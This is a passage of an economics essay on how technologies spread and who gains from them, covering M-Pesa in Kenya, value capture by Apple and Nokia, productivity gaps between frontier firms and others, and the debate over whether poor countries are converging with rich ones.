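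In 2007, the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message. The sender hands cash to a local agent, who credits the sender's phone, and the recipient can withdraw the money from another agent. Kenya had only 2,700 cash machines, but M-Pesa eventually had 110,000 agents.

Suri and Jack surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and were able to interview 1,608 of them again in 2014. They compared households by how many more M-Pesa agents opened within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because users were richer and better educated. They argue that the agent openings were unrelated to how local households would otherwise have fared, so differences in consumption by 2014 reflect access to M-Pesa.

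For each additional M-Pesa agent nearby, households consumed about 1.2% more per person in 2014, and households headed by women consumed 3.1% more. Extrapolating to the whole country, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted at least 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 a day. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

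Households overall showed no significant gain when the measure was growth in consumption since 2008 instead of its level in 2014. For each additional agent, consumption grew by an extra 1.4% in households headed by women and by 0.5% less in those headed by men, although the evidence for the slower growth is weak. Gubbins suggests that M-Pesa may have helped to move money from the second group to the first. If so, some of the fall in poverty came from redistribution, such as relatives sending money, rather than from higher total income. However, 2008 is an imperfect starting point because M-Pesa had already been running for over a year.

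Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject Suri and Jack's poverty estimate. They point out that almost 46% of Kenya's small businesses close within a year, and that new traders take customers from existing ones. The closures weaken the estimate less than the critics suggest, because Suri and Jack measured household consumption in 2014, after many of the new businesses would already have failed. The lost customers are a bigger problem, because the survey could include existing traders who lived near the new agents but would miss losses spread evenly across a wider area.

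Debt could also make the gains look larger than they are. A household that borrows to spend will seem better off until it has to repay. M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that runs on M-Pesa, has more than 15 million accounts.

Suri and Jack's study compares households that gained many agents nearby with households that gained few, so Bateman and colleagues are wrong to say it has no comparison group. They have a stronger case when they ask whether agents simply chose places with better prospects. Suri and Jack found that earlier food consumption did not predict where agents would open, but Gubbins notes that agent numbers grew differently where more people already had bank accounts.

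The 194,000 figure is therefore too uncertain to treat as a count of families. The survey also left out the far north and dropped Nairobi, and it lost 35% of the remaining households over six years. Two findings are more secure. M-Pesa helped families through illness and lost income because relatives could send money quickly, an earlier finding by Suri and Jack that has held up on re-analysis. Households headed by women also did better where more agents opened, even after Suri and Jack adjusted for the missing households. Mobile money increased remittances by 28% in Bangladesh, according to the Gates Foundation's *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021), although the foundation promotes such services and helped fund Suri and Jack's research.

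Safaricom also gained a great deal. M-Pesa brought in $415 million of revenue in 2016, and Safaricom's profit from all its services reached $620 million in 2019. Bateman and colleagues object that most of this wealth went abroad. The British company Vodafone owned 40% of Safaricom and other investors, mostly foreign, held 25%, but Kenya's government owned the remaining 35%. Customers could still benefit while Safaricom made high profits, since many previously had to travel or send cash with somebody else. The profits show that a dominant operator can earn a lot even when its customers are poor.

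### People within reach of a signal who do not use it

These studies mostly concern calls, text messages and simple payments, which work on the cheapest phones. Mobile internet has spread less evenly. By the industry's own estimates in 2025, only about 4% of the world's people lived outside the range of a mobile internet signal, but more than a third lived within range and did not use it. Most people who are offline therefore already have coverage and need something else, such as a cheaper handset, help with reading or a reason to go online.

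Even where almost everyone has a phone, some people use theirs for much less than others. In Kenya, 78% of adults used M-Pesa by about 2016, and the other 22% were generally poorer, less educated and more likely to be women. Intensity of use also differs between countries.

### Who kept the price of a handset

Many companies supply parts for a phone, but one of them can keep most of the profit. The researchers Jason Dedrick, Kenneth Kraemer and Greg Linden began with the iPod, the music player that Apple sold before the iPhone. Dedrick (2012) divides the price of a $299 model as follows:

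| Recipient | Share of price |
|---|---|
| Apple's margin | 25% |
| Distribution and retail | 25% |
| Margins of Japanese suppliers | 9% |
| Margins of other American suppliers | 2% |
| Margins of Korean suppliers | 1% |
| Margins of Taiwanese suppliers | 1% |
| Direct labour and inputs not broken down further | 36% |

Assembly and testing cost an estimated $3.86, or just over 1% of the price. A country that assembles a device may therefore export the whole product but earn very little from it.

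Apple did even better with the iPhone. *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (2013) found that Apple kept the largest share of the value of both the iPhone and the iPad. Apple kept nearly 60% of the price of the iPhone 4, released in 2010, while workers in China received less than 2%. By 2017, Apple earned most of the smartphone industry's profits. Dedrick and Kraemer (2017), in *Intangible assets and value capture in global value chains*, attribute this to high prices, large margins and the number of iPhones sold.

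Makers of notebook computers kept a smaller share of their products' value than Apple did. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, explain the difference partly by appropriability, complementary assets and bargaining power. Most notebook makers bought operating systems from Microsoft and processors from Intel, and their rivals could buy the same ones. Apple designed its own software and hardware to work together and ran its own online store, so no other company could sell the same combination.

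A phone maker can keep a large share of a phone's price and still receive only a small share of its benefits. If a Kerala fisherman bought a phone for about 5,000 rupees and his profits rose by 184 rupees a day, he gained about 53,000 rupees in a year of 24 fishing days a month. If the maker had kept 25% of the price, as Apple did with the iPod, it would have earned 1,250 rupees, or 2.4% of the fisherman's first-year gain. A 60% share of the price would still have been less than 6% of that gain.

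The first of these figures is close to Nordhaus's 2.2% for the whole economy, but the two measure different things. The maker's margin still has to pay for research and marketing, and the phone company also charges for calls. Most phone owners also gain much less money from their phones than these fishermen did. But the calculation leaves out the gains of shoppers and of fishermen without phones, who paid the maker nothing.

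### How Nokia lost its lead

The Finnish firm Nokia was the leading phone company before Apple. It overtook Motorola in 1998 to become the world's largest handset maker, and was selling close to 40% of the world's phones when the first iPhone appeared in 2007. Its profits fell by 30% in the third quarter of 2008, according to figures in *The Role of Value Networks in the Design of Mobile Platforms*. Apple was only part of the cause, since the financial crisis was also hurting sales. But Nokia never recovered its position. Samsung overtook it in 2012, and Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

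Nokia's complementary assets had lost much of their value. Its skill at making reliable phones cheaply and selling them in almost every country had mattered when people used phones for calls and texts, but smartphone buyers cared more about software and apps. Developers wrote apps for the iPhone and for Android, an operating system that Google let other manufacturers use for free. Samsung and, later, several Chinese companies could then sell Android phones for much less than an iPhone. Apple took most of the profits, but its rivals brought many of the same capabilities to people who could not afford its products.

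Replacing a leader can take a long time. Nokia was the largest maker for about 14 years, and Apple was still earning most of the industry's profits a decade after the first iPhone. Apple also has power over app developers, who must accept its terms to reach iPhone owners.

Neither company turned its lead into general dominance, and neither did its home country. One reason is that anyone who buys a phone can use most of its capabilities. Nokia's rivals and firms in every other industry could use Nokia phones to run their own businesses. A better phone also did little to speed up the design of the next one, so Nokia's early success did not make its engineers steadily faster than everyone else's. Finland gained jobs and tax revenue while Nokia led and lost much of both when Nokia fell, but Finland never gained control over the countries where people used Nokia's phones.

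## Computing: why the best firms gained most from machines anyone could buy

Computing became cheaper for everyone, but the most productive firms pulled further ahead of others in their industries. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard, with most of the improvement coming after about 1940. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimated that computer power grew 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

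Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the series by matching processors' scores on standard tests with their release prices. They found that a given amount of computation on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, cost about a hundredth as much in 2022 as in 2000. The next table converts their logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages and includes GPUs, the graphics processors that now do most machine learning.

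| Period | Yearly fall in cost, CPUs | Yearly fall in cost, GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% |

The CPU figures average four tests that gave quite different results, and on one of them the cost rose after 2015.

Firms around the world could buy computers at broadly similar prices. From 2006 they could also rent computing from Amazon, and by 2020 about 53% of British businesses paid for cloud services. If access to computers were all that mattered, lagging firms should have caught up.

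The OECD paper *The best versus the rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016) used company accounts from 24 mostly rich countries to compare firms at the "global frontier" with all the other firms in the data, leaving out those with 20 or fewer employees. The frontier was the most productive 5% of firms in each industry and year across all the countries combined, about 80 firms in a typical industry.

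| | Frontier firms' yearly growth in labour productivity, 2001–2013 | Other firms' yearly growth | Rise in the ratio over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | 46% |

The other firms gained in absolute terms, by about 7% in manufacturing and 5% in services over the whole period, but fell much further behind the frontier firms. By 2013, frontier firms were three to four times as productive as the rest. About three-quarters of the growth in this gap had happened by 2007, so the financial crisis was not the main cause. Because the firms in the top 5% change from year to year, these figures measure the gap between the top and the rest, not the progress of particular companies.

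In manufacturing, capital per worker grew slightly faster in the other firms than at the frontier, so a shortage of equipment does not explain the gap. Frontier firms got more out of the resources they had. Some of this may come from spending on training and reorganisation, much of which company accounts leave out.

### Why the same computer is worth more to some firms

Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a large firm can spread the cost over more sales. Suppose a stock-control system saves a retailer 2% of its sales each year but costs a fixed amount to build and run. The net gain, as a share of sales, is

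net gain = 2% − (cost of system / sales)

| Retailer's yearly sales | Net gain if the system costs $10 million a year | Net gain if it costs $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.9% | 1.99% |
| $1 billion | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| $500 million | 0% | 1.8% |
| $100 million | does not buy | 1.0% |

When the system costs $10 million, the largest retailer gains almost twice as much per dollar of sales as one a tenth of its size, and the smallest does not buy it. When the cost falls to $1 million, all four buy it, and the two largest gain almost the same amount per dollar of sales. Cheaper computing should therefore help smaller firms catch up if the system stays the same.

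But large firms also used cheap computing to build more ambitious systems, which still needed expensive programmers. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Walmart, which invested heavily in technology to track its supply chain and manage its stock. Smaller competitors arguably could not have afforded this. Large firms have also been quicker than small ones to adopt AI.

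The second mechanism is management. Output per hour grew faster in Europe than in the United States from 1980 to 1995 (2.3% a year versus 1.3%), but more slowly from 1995 to 2006 (1.4% versus 2.2%). In the later period, Europe kept pace in the industries that made information technology (IT), but not in those that used it heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade.

This could have been due to something about America, such as its larger market or lighter regulation, or to how American firms operate. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, separated these explanations by studying American-owned workplaces in Britain, which operated under the same conditions as their neighbours. Among more than 11,000 British establishments, those owned by American multinationals got more output from their IT than those owned by other multinationals or by purely British firms. The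 difference was greatest in the industries behind America's acceleration.

Bloom and colleagues compared British sites before and after takeovers to check whether American companies had simply bought ones that already used computers well. IT became more productive after takeovers by American companies, but not after takeovers by multinationals from other countries.

A second dataset, covering firms in seven European countries, included a survey of management practices. American firms scored higher on "people management", which covers promotions, rewards, hiring and firing, and this explained most of their advantage in using IT. Bloom and colleagues assume only that these practices work well with IT, not that they are better in general. For example, a computerised till can show which products sell at which hours, but that helps little if the manager cannot change who works when.

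In their model, management determines how strongly output responds to IT. If labour and other inputs stay the same, output is proportional to

C^(α + σO)

where C is the amount of IT capital, O measures management practices, α is the response to IT when O is zero, and σ is the extra response that management adds. Suppose the whole exponent is 0.04 for an ordinary firm and 0.06 for a well-managed one (these numbers are only an illustration). If both increase their IT capital a hundredfold, the ordinary firm's output rises by 20% and the well-managed firm's by 32%. Its output relative to the other's has then risen by 10%, although both firms paid the same price and bought the same amount. A fall in the price of computing can therefore help every buyer and widen the gap between them. The well-managed firm also has more reason to buy computers, and American-owned firms did use more IT.

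The third mechanism is software that rivals cannot buy. Firms invest about $250 billion a year in proprietary software, according to *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020). Bessen tested whether these systems raise concentration, the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest firms. Large firms may build more software just because they are large, so a correlation would not settle this. Bessen therefore used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate differences in IT use that do not result from concentration or share its other causes. The systems accounted for most of the rise in concentration, and the top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. An earlier version, *Information Technology & Industry Concentration* (2017), also linked the systems to higher productivity and profit margins at the top four firms compared with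 the rest.

The result depends on how well the method controls for other causes, but it fits Teece's account of complementary assets. Rivals can see what a retailer stocks and charges, but not the code and data behind those decisions. Data from past customers also make the system more useful, and a new competitor has none.

Proprietary systems may hold followers back as well as help leaders. Unusually productive small firms would normally grow by taking customers from less productive ones. In an interview for Capitalisn't's *Why Software Actually Slows Innovation*, Bessen says these firms grow more slowly in industries where the dominant firms invest more in proprietary IT. *Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, 2024) adds that followers may catch up slowly in industries that demand more ability to absorb new knowledge, because they may be unable to find the skilled people or sustain the investment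 they need. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that firms further behind the frontier still tended to improve faster, but this effect weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the end of their data.

### Superstar firms and rival explanations

Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census from 1982 onwards to study how the success of an industry's most productive firms, which they call superstars, affects workers. Sales became more concentrated within industries across most of the private sector, and the share of American employees working for firms with more than 5,000 staff rose from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016.

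Labour's share of income also fell, mainly because sales moved between firms, not because the average firm paid out a smaller share. In the model, a firm's labour share is

labour share = α / m

where α measures labour's role in production and m is the markup, the firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. Suppose α is 0.66. A typical firm with a markup of 1.1 pays 60% of its value added to workers, while a superstar with a markup of 1.5 pays 44%. If superstars grow from 20% to 40% of the industry, labour's share falls from about 57% to 54%, even though neither kind of firm has changed. Workers at leading firms can still do well. In the OECD data, average pay was over $20,000 a year higher at frontier firms than elsewhere.

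Computing is not the only possible cause of these changes. Some economists blame weaker enforcement of American competition law. Autor and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because trends were similar in Europe, where the authorities had acted more aggressively against large firms. Productivity and innovation also grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, which would be surprising if their leaders had merely stopped competing. The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* describes rising concentration in Europe and North America. Leading business groups gained more market share in industries that relied heavily on software, research and other intangible assets.

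Competition still seems to affect how wide the gap becomes. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that an industry's overall productivity was lower where the gap between its firms had grown more. A 35% increase in the gap was associated with 3.5% lower productivity. This is hard to explain if leaders were improving faster while everyone else carried on as before. It is in some tension with the finding by Autor and colleagues, although they measured the top firms' share of sales rather than the spread of productivity between firms.

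The gap also grew more in industries where governments had done less to remove barriers to competition. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal calculate that if retail and professional services had opened up as much as telecommunications did, the gap might have grown up to 50% less on average. These barriers are often rules that keep new firms out, which is a different problem from weak enforcement against monopolies. They assume that reform caused the difference between industries, so the 50% is best read as an upper estimate.

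Globalisation does not easily explain these changes, because labour's share also fell in retail, wholesale trade and utilities, which have little exposure to foreign competition. Within manufacturing, Autor and colleagues found that labour's share fell no more in industries more exposed to trade. The productivity gap that the OECD measured also widened more in services than in manufacturing. Trade may still have strengthened the effect of computing, since a firm that sells worldwide can spread the cost of its software over more customers.

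Part of the gap could be measurement error. Researchers usually know a firm's revenue but not its prices, so a firm that raises its prices can appear to have become more productive. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal corrected for this by estimating markups, and most of the gap remained. In services, the correction removed about a third of the widening before the financial crisis. In manufacturing, rising markups did not appear to drive the gap.

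Measures of concentration are also disputed. When a national chain opens in a town with one local shop, national concentration may rise even though the town's shoppers have more choice. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that some research has found that employment has become less concentrated locally. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy* used data up to 2022 and found that the proportions of American industries with high, medium and low concentration had stayed fairly stable over the past 20 years. ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025) also disputes the alarm about concentration. Both are policy groups taking a side in the debate over competition law, but their point is compatible with the work on superstars, because large firms can gain share in an industry that remains far from a monopoly.

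Longer-run data weaken the case that computing began the trend. Research quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Growth of Big Business 1900-2020* (2026) found that in many countries the share of sales going to the largest 1% of firms by sales rose from about 50% in the early 20th century to around 80% now. Large firms were therefore increasing their share of sales long before most businesses had a computer. The share of jobs at the largest 1% of firms by number of employees stayed at roughly half. Computing probably strengthened an older advantage of size. The comparison of American and other multinationals in Britain is better evidence of computing's separate effect than any national trend.

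### Whether the gap is still growing

The OECD's ten-year review extends its comparison of frontier and other firms to 2020 and still describes the gap as widening. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) also reports growing differences between firms. It found that a 1% increase in the spread in productivity between firms was associated with a 0.06 percentage point lower growth rate for an industry.

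Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, show that whether leaders pulled ahead depends on how leaders are defined. Labour productivity growth in American manufacturing fell from about 3.5% a year in 1987–2007 to almost zero in 2010–2022. The paper first defines leaders as the largest 10% of listed firms in each industry, by employment or revenue. Productivity growth slowed for both these leaders and their followers, and neither group pulled ahead.

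They then defined leaders as the most productive 10%. These firms kept growing while the followers stagnated and accounted for 88% of the slowdown. This agrees with the OECD's finding, but the most productive firms were fairly small and often dropped out of the top 10%. A very productive firm with a few hundred workers does little to raise its industry's average productivity or to give anyone dominance of the industry.

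In the four industries that had grown fastest before 2007, leading firms' productivity growth fell sharply even though they raised their R&D spending relative to their size. Lashkari and Pearce estimate that an industry's productivity responds a third to a half less to R&D when they include the years after 2006. A leader may therefore gain much less from reinvesting its profits than it did before.

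In retail, too, the trend in the productivity gap depends on whether larger stores count for more. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the gap between the bottom and middle stores grew from 1987 to 2017. When the researchers gave more weight to stores with more employees, the gap started smaller and shrank. They suggest that more activity had moved into chain stores with similar productivity. A company that spreads a good system through its branches can thus narrow the differences between most workplaces while leaving independent shops further behind.

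### Leaders that lost their place

The arrival of computing hurt many of the firms that had led before it. The American stock market was worth more than a year's GDP in 1972 but only 0.45 of GDP by 1974, and it stayed near that level for a decade before climbing to more than twice GDP by 2000. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) argues that investors in the early 1970s expected IT to make existing firms' equipment and methods obsolete. Prices fell at once because the firms that would lose were already on the market, while many of the firms that would win did not yet exist.

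Takeovers might have forced the old firms to change sooner, but Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that takeovers were too weak to do so until the mid-1980s. In an earlier paper with the same title, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) suggest that large or old firms tend to stick with technologies that have lost momentum.

The jump in oil prices that began in late 1973 is an obvious alternative explanation for the fall in share prices. Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that oil prices, greater market volatility and bubbles each fail to explain some of the facts. But their own explanation works only if investors foresaw, by early 1973, a change that new firms would bring about more than ten years later. Such foresight seems doubtful given that, on Nordhaus's account, investors badly overvalued technology firms in the late 1990s. The paper provides better evidence that many incumbents were slow to adopt IT than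 that their slowness caused the whole fall in share prices.

Even IBM, the leading computer maker, lost its place. It dominated the market for mainframes, the large machines that companies and governments bought in the 1960s and 1970s, and many customers had built their operations around them. But its 1981 personal computer used an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and both suppliers could sell to IBM's rivals. Intel and Microsoft profited from the compatible machines that displaced IBM's, while IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993.

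IBM's sales force and long relationships with big organisations were worth less when individuals and small firms began to buy computers. They were also little help in building a search engine or an online shop, and newer companies such as Google and Amazon took the lead on the internet. IBM remained large and profitable, so it lost ground mainly relative to other companies. Having an idea early did not guarantee profits either. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968, but other organisations made most of the money from it.

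The market for personal computers remained highly concentrated after IBM lost its lead, because most machines ran Microsoft's software on Intel's processors. Concentration measures the leaders' share of a market at one moment, not how long they stay in the lead. The leader could change every decade in an industry where the top firm always has 60% of sales, and stay the same for a century in one where it has only 20%.

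Firms that lead in sales seem to have become harder to displace. The news site EnterpriseAM quotes Bessen as saying that the chance of a top-four firm dropping out of the top four within four years has fallen from over 20% to around 10%. At a constant 20%, half of the leading firms would lose their places within about 12 years, compared with about 26 years at 10%. Computing may have first displaced firms whose methods it made obsolete and later protected those that had built the best systems.

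The group of most productive firms changes much faster. In services, 33% of the firms the OECD placed at the productivity frontier in 2001–2003 had already been there two years earlier. By 2011–2013 this had risen to 43%, but more than half were still newcomers. Firms can therefore keep their customers for decades without remaining the most productive in their industry.

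## Why countries with the same technologies grew apart, and when they caught up

Countries, like firms, can own the same machines and produce very different amounts with them. In 1820, average income per head in 17 countries that economists group as "Western", including Japan, was 1.9 times the average elsewhere. By 2000 it was 7.2 times, even though electricity, the telephone and the car had reached almost every country.

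Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, explain much of this divergence by measuring two ways a country can lag. Its adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use there. Its intensity of use is how much it uses the technology after adopting it, relative to the country's size. They estimated both for 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning mule of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. Over those two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags fell towards those of rich countries, but their intensity of use fell further behind.

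### How a curve reveals a lag and an intensity

Comin and Mestieri can estimate when telephones arrived in a country without a record of its first telephone. They plot the number of telephones relative to GDP over time, on a logarithmic scale. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply at first and then settling into a steady trend. A country that adopts late has a curve further to the right, and a country that uses the technology less has a lower one.

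In their model, a technology improves through a stream of new versions. A country that has only just adopted it gains a lot from each extra version, because it has so few. The logarithm of use therefore includes a term proportional to

ln(years since adoption)

With the paper's average values, this part of telephone use roughly doubles between the fifth and tenth years after adoption, but rises by only about 11% between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth.

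The telephone dates from 1876. The average country adopted it 49 years later, in 1925, but a tenth of countries did so within four years. In 1930, the adoption curve of a country that started in 1880 was almost straight, while that of a country that started in 1925 was steep and bending quickly. A statistician can use how fast a curve bends to work out how long ago the country started. By the 1970s the two curves were nearly parallel, and any remaining vertical gap between them was a difference in how intensively the countries used telephones.

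Rich countries buy more telephones partly because they are rich, so Comin and Mestieri assume that demand rises in proportion to national income and remove that effect. They also remove trends that affect every technology in a group of countries, then convert what remains into productivity. An intensity of 50% therefore means a technology is half as productive in a country as in the West, not that the country has half as many machines.

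| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
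| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

These averages include the Western countries, so they understate the gap between the West and everyone else. Comin and Mestieri also fitted separate trends for the two groups, which give the following figures.

| Year of invention | Adoption lag in the West | Adoption lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
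| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in adoption lags shrank from 42 years to about three. The fall in intensity is much less regular. The trend explains only 11% of the variation outside the West, and the gap was wider for cars than for mobile phones.

### From technology to income

If lags, intensities and the growth rate all stay constant, the model gives a simple formula for the long-run ratio of Western income to income elsewhere:

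income ratio = e^(g × difference in lags + intensity gap / 0.7)

Here g is the growth rate of the leading economies, and the intensity gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' intensities. Dividing by 0.7 accounts for the extra equipment and materials that a more productive economy can buy. The part that depends on lags matches the formula for a follower that stays a fixed number of years behind a growing leader.

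| Lags and intensities | Growth of the leaders | Ratio from lags alone | Ratio from intensity alone | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for technologies of 1820 | 0.2% | 1.09 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| As for technologies of 1820 | 2% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| As for technologies of 1983 | 2% | 1.07 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

When the leading economies grew by 0.2% a year, as Western Europe did before industrialisation, adopting technologies 42 years late made a country only slightly poorer. At 2% growth, the same delay more than doubled the income gap. The Industrial Revolution could therefore widen income gaps even if no country's adoption lag grew longer. By the late 20th century, nearly all of the gap came from differences in how intensively countries used technologies, and almost none came from adoption lags.

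Incomes take many decades to reach these ratios because old technologies stay in use. Comin and Mestieri simulated a world in which the technological frontier speeds up in 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine. Western growth picks up only around 1830, and growth elsewhere around 1870. By 1900 the income gap has widened by 32%. Lags account for half of this, since differences in lags alone would have widened the gap by 16%. During the 20th century, shrinking lags on their own would have brought the gap almost back to its 1820 level, but the divergence in intensity outweighed them, and by 2000 the simulated gap is 2.95 times as large as in 1820.

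The actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9, so Comin and Mestieri conclude that technology diffusion accounts for about 75% of the increase. Their 2013 working paper put it at 80%. The simulated income ratio for 2000, 7.4, is close to the actual ratio of 7.2 partly by luck, because the model starts with too large a gap in 1820 (2.5 instead of 1.9) and then widens it too little.

### Whether low intensity causes poverty or follows from it

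The biggest weakness of this account is that nobody knows why intensity diverged. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity as what remains after removing the effects of lags, income and shared trends. This remainder could reflect taxes, a shortage of credit, a lack of roads for cars, or interest groups that block a technology.

Cause and effect might also run the other way, with low income reducing intensity. Comin and Mestieri partly tested this by letting demand for technology rise faster than income. Diffusion then explained 67% of the divergence instead of 75%, so poor people's smaller budgets are probably not the main reason. But they estimated how demand responds to income from only three rich countries (the United States, Britain and France). Poverty can also act indirectly, by leaving a country with few engineers or an unreliable power supply, and their method would count that as low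 intensity. The 75% is therefore not the share of the gap that would have disappeared if poor countries had simply received more machines.

Newer technologies do not seem to need more capital than older ones, so capital requirements do not easily explain the growing gap between countries. Geography and institutions do not easily explain it either, because geography has not changed and, according to Comin and Mestieri, the quality of institutions has converged.

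The data are also patchy. Comin and Mestieri had figures on all 25 technologies for only nine countries, and discarded 35% of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. The spindle figures come from 23 countries and those for heart surgery from 16. All 25 technologies succeeded and were considered worth counting, so they may not represent technology in general. Income data for 1820 are even scarcer. To calculate growth outside the West from 1820 to 2000, Comin and Mestieri had to fill in a typical starting income in 106 of 145 cases.

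### Britain's lead and the countries that copied it

Britain industrialised first, and its share of world output rose and then fell. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it produced about 5% of world output in 1820, 9% in 1870, 8% in 1913 and 3% by the end of the 20th century. British income per head rose almost sixfold between 1870 and the late 1990s, so the country became much richer even as its share shrank. Some of the relative decline came from faster population growth elsewhere, but much of it came from other countries adopting industrial methods.

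Britain had tried to keep those methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but people evaded these controls. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery there largely from memory.

A follower that shortens its lag grows faster than the leader. Suppose the leader grows by 2% a year and a follower starts 50 years behind. If the follower is only 10 years behind after 40 years, it has covered 80 years of the leader's path in 40, so its growth has averaged about 4% a year. Once the lag stops shrinking, its growth falls back to 2%. In Krugman's model, a follower shortens its lag by raising the rate at which it learns to make the leader's products.

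Japan, South Korea and later China grew by importing machines, licensing foreign designs and taking products apart to see how they worked. South Korea's income per head was roughly a tenth of America's in 1960 and more than half of it by 2010. The political scientist David Kang notes in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of book reviews with a reply, that China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year from 1990 to 2019, enough to multiply output about 14 times. Japan, which was already rich, grew by only 1% a year over the same period.

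Catching up took more than buying equipment. Ding cites the economist Xiaodong Zhu's estimate that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher multifactor productivity, not from extra labour or capital. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, successful followers probably had to raise their intensity of use as well as shorten their adoption lags.

### Whether poor countries in general have caught up

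East Asia's catch-up was an exception for most of the late 20th century. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) tested whether poor countries in general were catching up by comparing each country's income with its growth over the following ten years. Richer countries tended to grow faster from 1985 to 1995, but poorer ones did from 2005 to 2015, when incomes converged at 0.7% a year.

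At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income grows about 1.6 percentage points a year faster, but would still need about a century to reach a third of the richer country's income.

Each country counts equally whatever its population, so the result does not depend on the large populations of China and India. It also holds when Kremer and colleagues leave out any one region or the countries rich in natural resources. It becomes stronger without sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the poorest countries have not been catching up.

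A follower can also gain on the leader because the leader has stalled, which does not raise the follower's own living standards. Kremer and colleagues found both slower growth in rich countries and faster growth elsewhere. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and slowest after 2000, while growth accelerated in the other three quarters during the 1990s. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, attribute the change mainly to faster growth in developing countries. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimates that close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from richer economies falling back, as Japan did after the early 1990s. The other two-thirds or so would then have come from poorer economies catching up, which fits reasonably well with Patel and colleagues.

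The main dispute is over method. Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Converging to Converge?*, argue that the result appears only because Kremer and colleagues ignore lasting differences between countries, such as unobserved features that keep some of them rich. When they instead compare each country with its own average, they find that countries return quickly to their usual income level and that this tendency has not strengthened since 1960. Kremer and colleagues reply that this answers a different question. I agree with them if the question is whether poor countries have gained on rich ones, because a country's usual income level is part of the gap. The criticism matters more for inferring that being poor in itself makes growth easier.

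Poor countries' policies also became more like those of rich ones. Kremer and colleagues could compare 20 measures over time, in areas such as education, investment and government finances, and 17 of them converged. Faster diffusion of technology may have helped too, but they did not measure it. Comin and Mestieri's simulation ends in 2000, about when convergence began, so shorter adoption lags may since have started to outweigh differences in intensity of use.

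Catch-up has weakened since then. A column reposted by Today in the Markets, using World Bank data, found almost no relationship between a country's income and its growth from 2015 to 2022. Between 2019 and 2022, poorer countries grew more slowly than richer ones. The pandemic may explain part of this, but the gap has not closed much since. At the end of 2025, income per head was higher than in 2019 in nearly all advanced economies, but lower in about one in four developing economies (World Bank, 2026).

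Nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with the richest countries since 2019, according to World Bank findings reported by Fortune (2026). In *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), the World Bank expects developing economies other than China and India to lose almost a decade of convergence. BusinessDay reports that income per head in developing economies will be about 6% below pre-pandemic forecasts in 2027, while rich countries will be back on their expected path. The clearest period of general catching up therefore lasted about 15 years, and progress is now much more uneven across countries.

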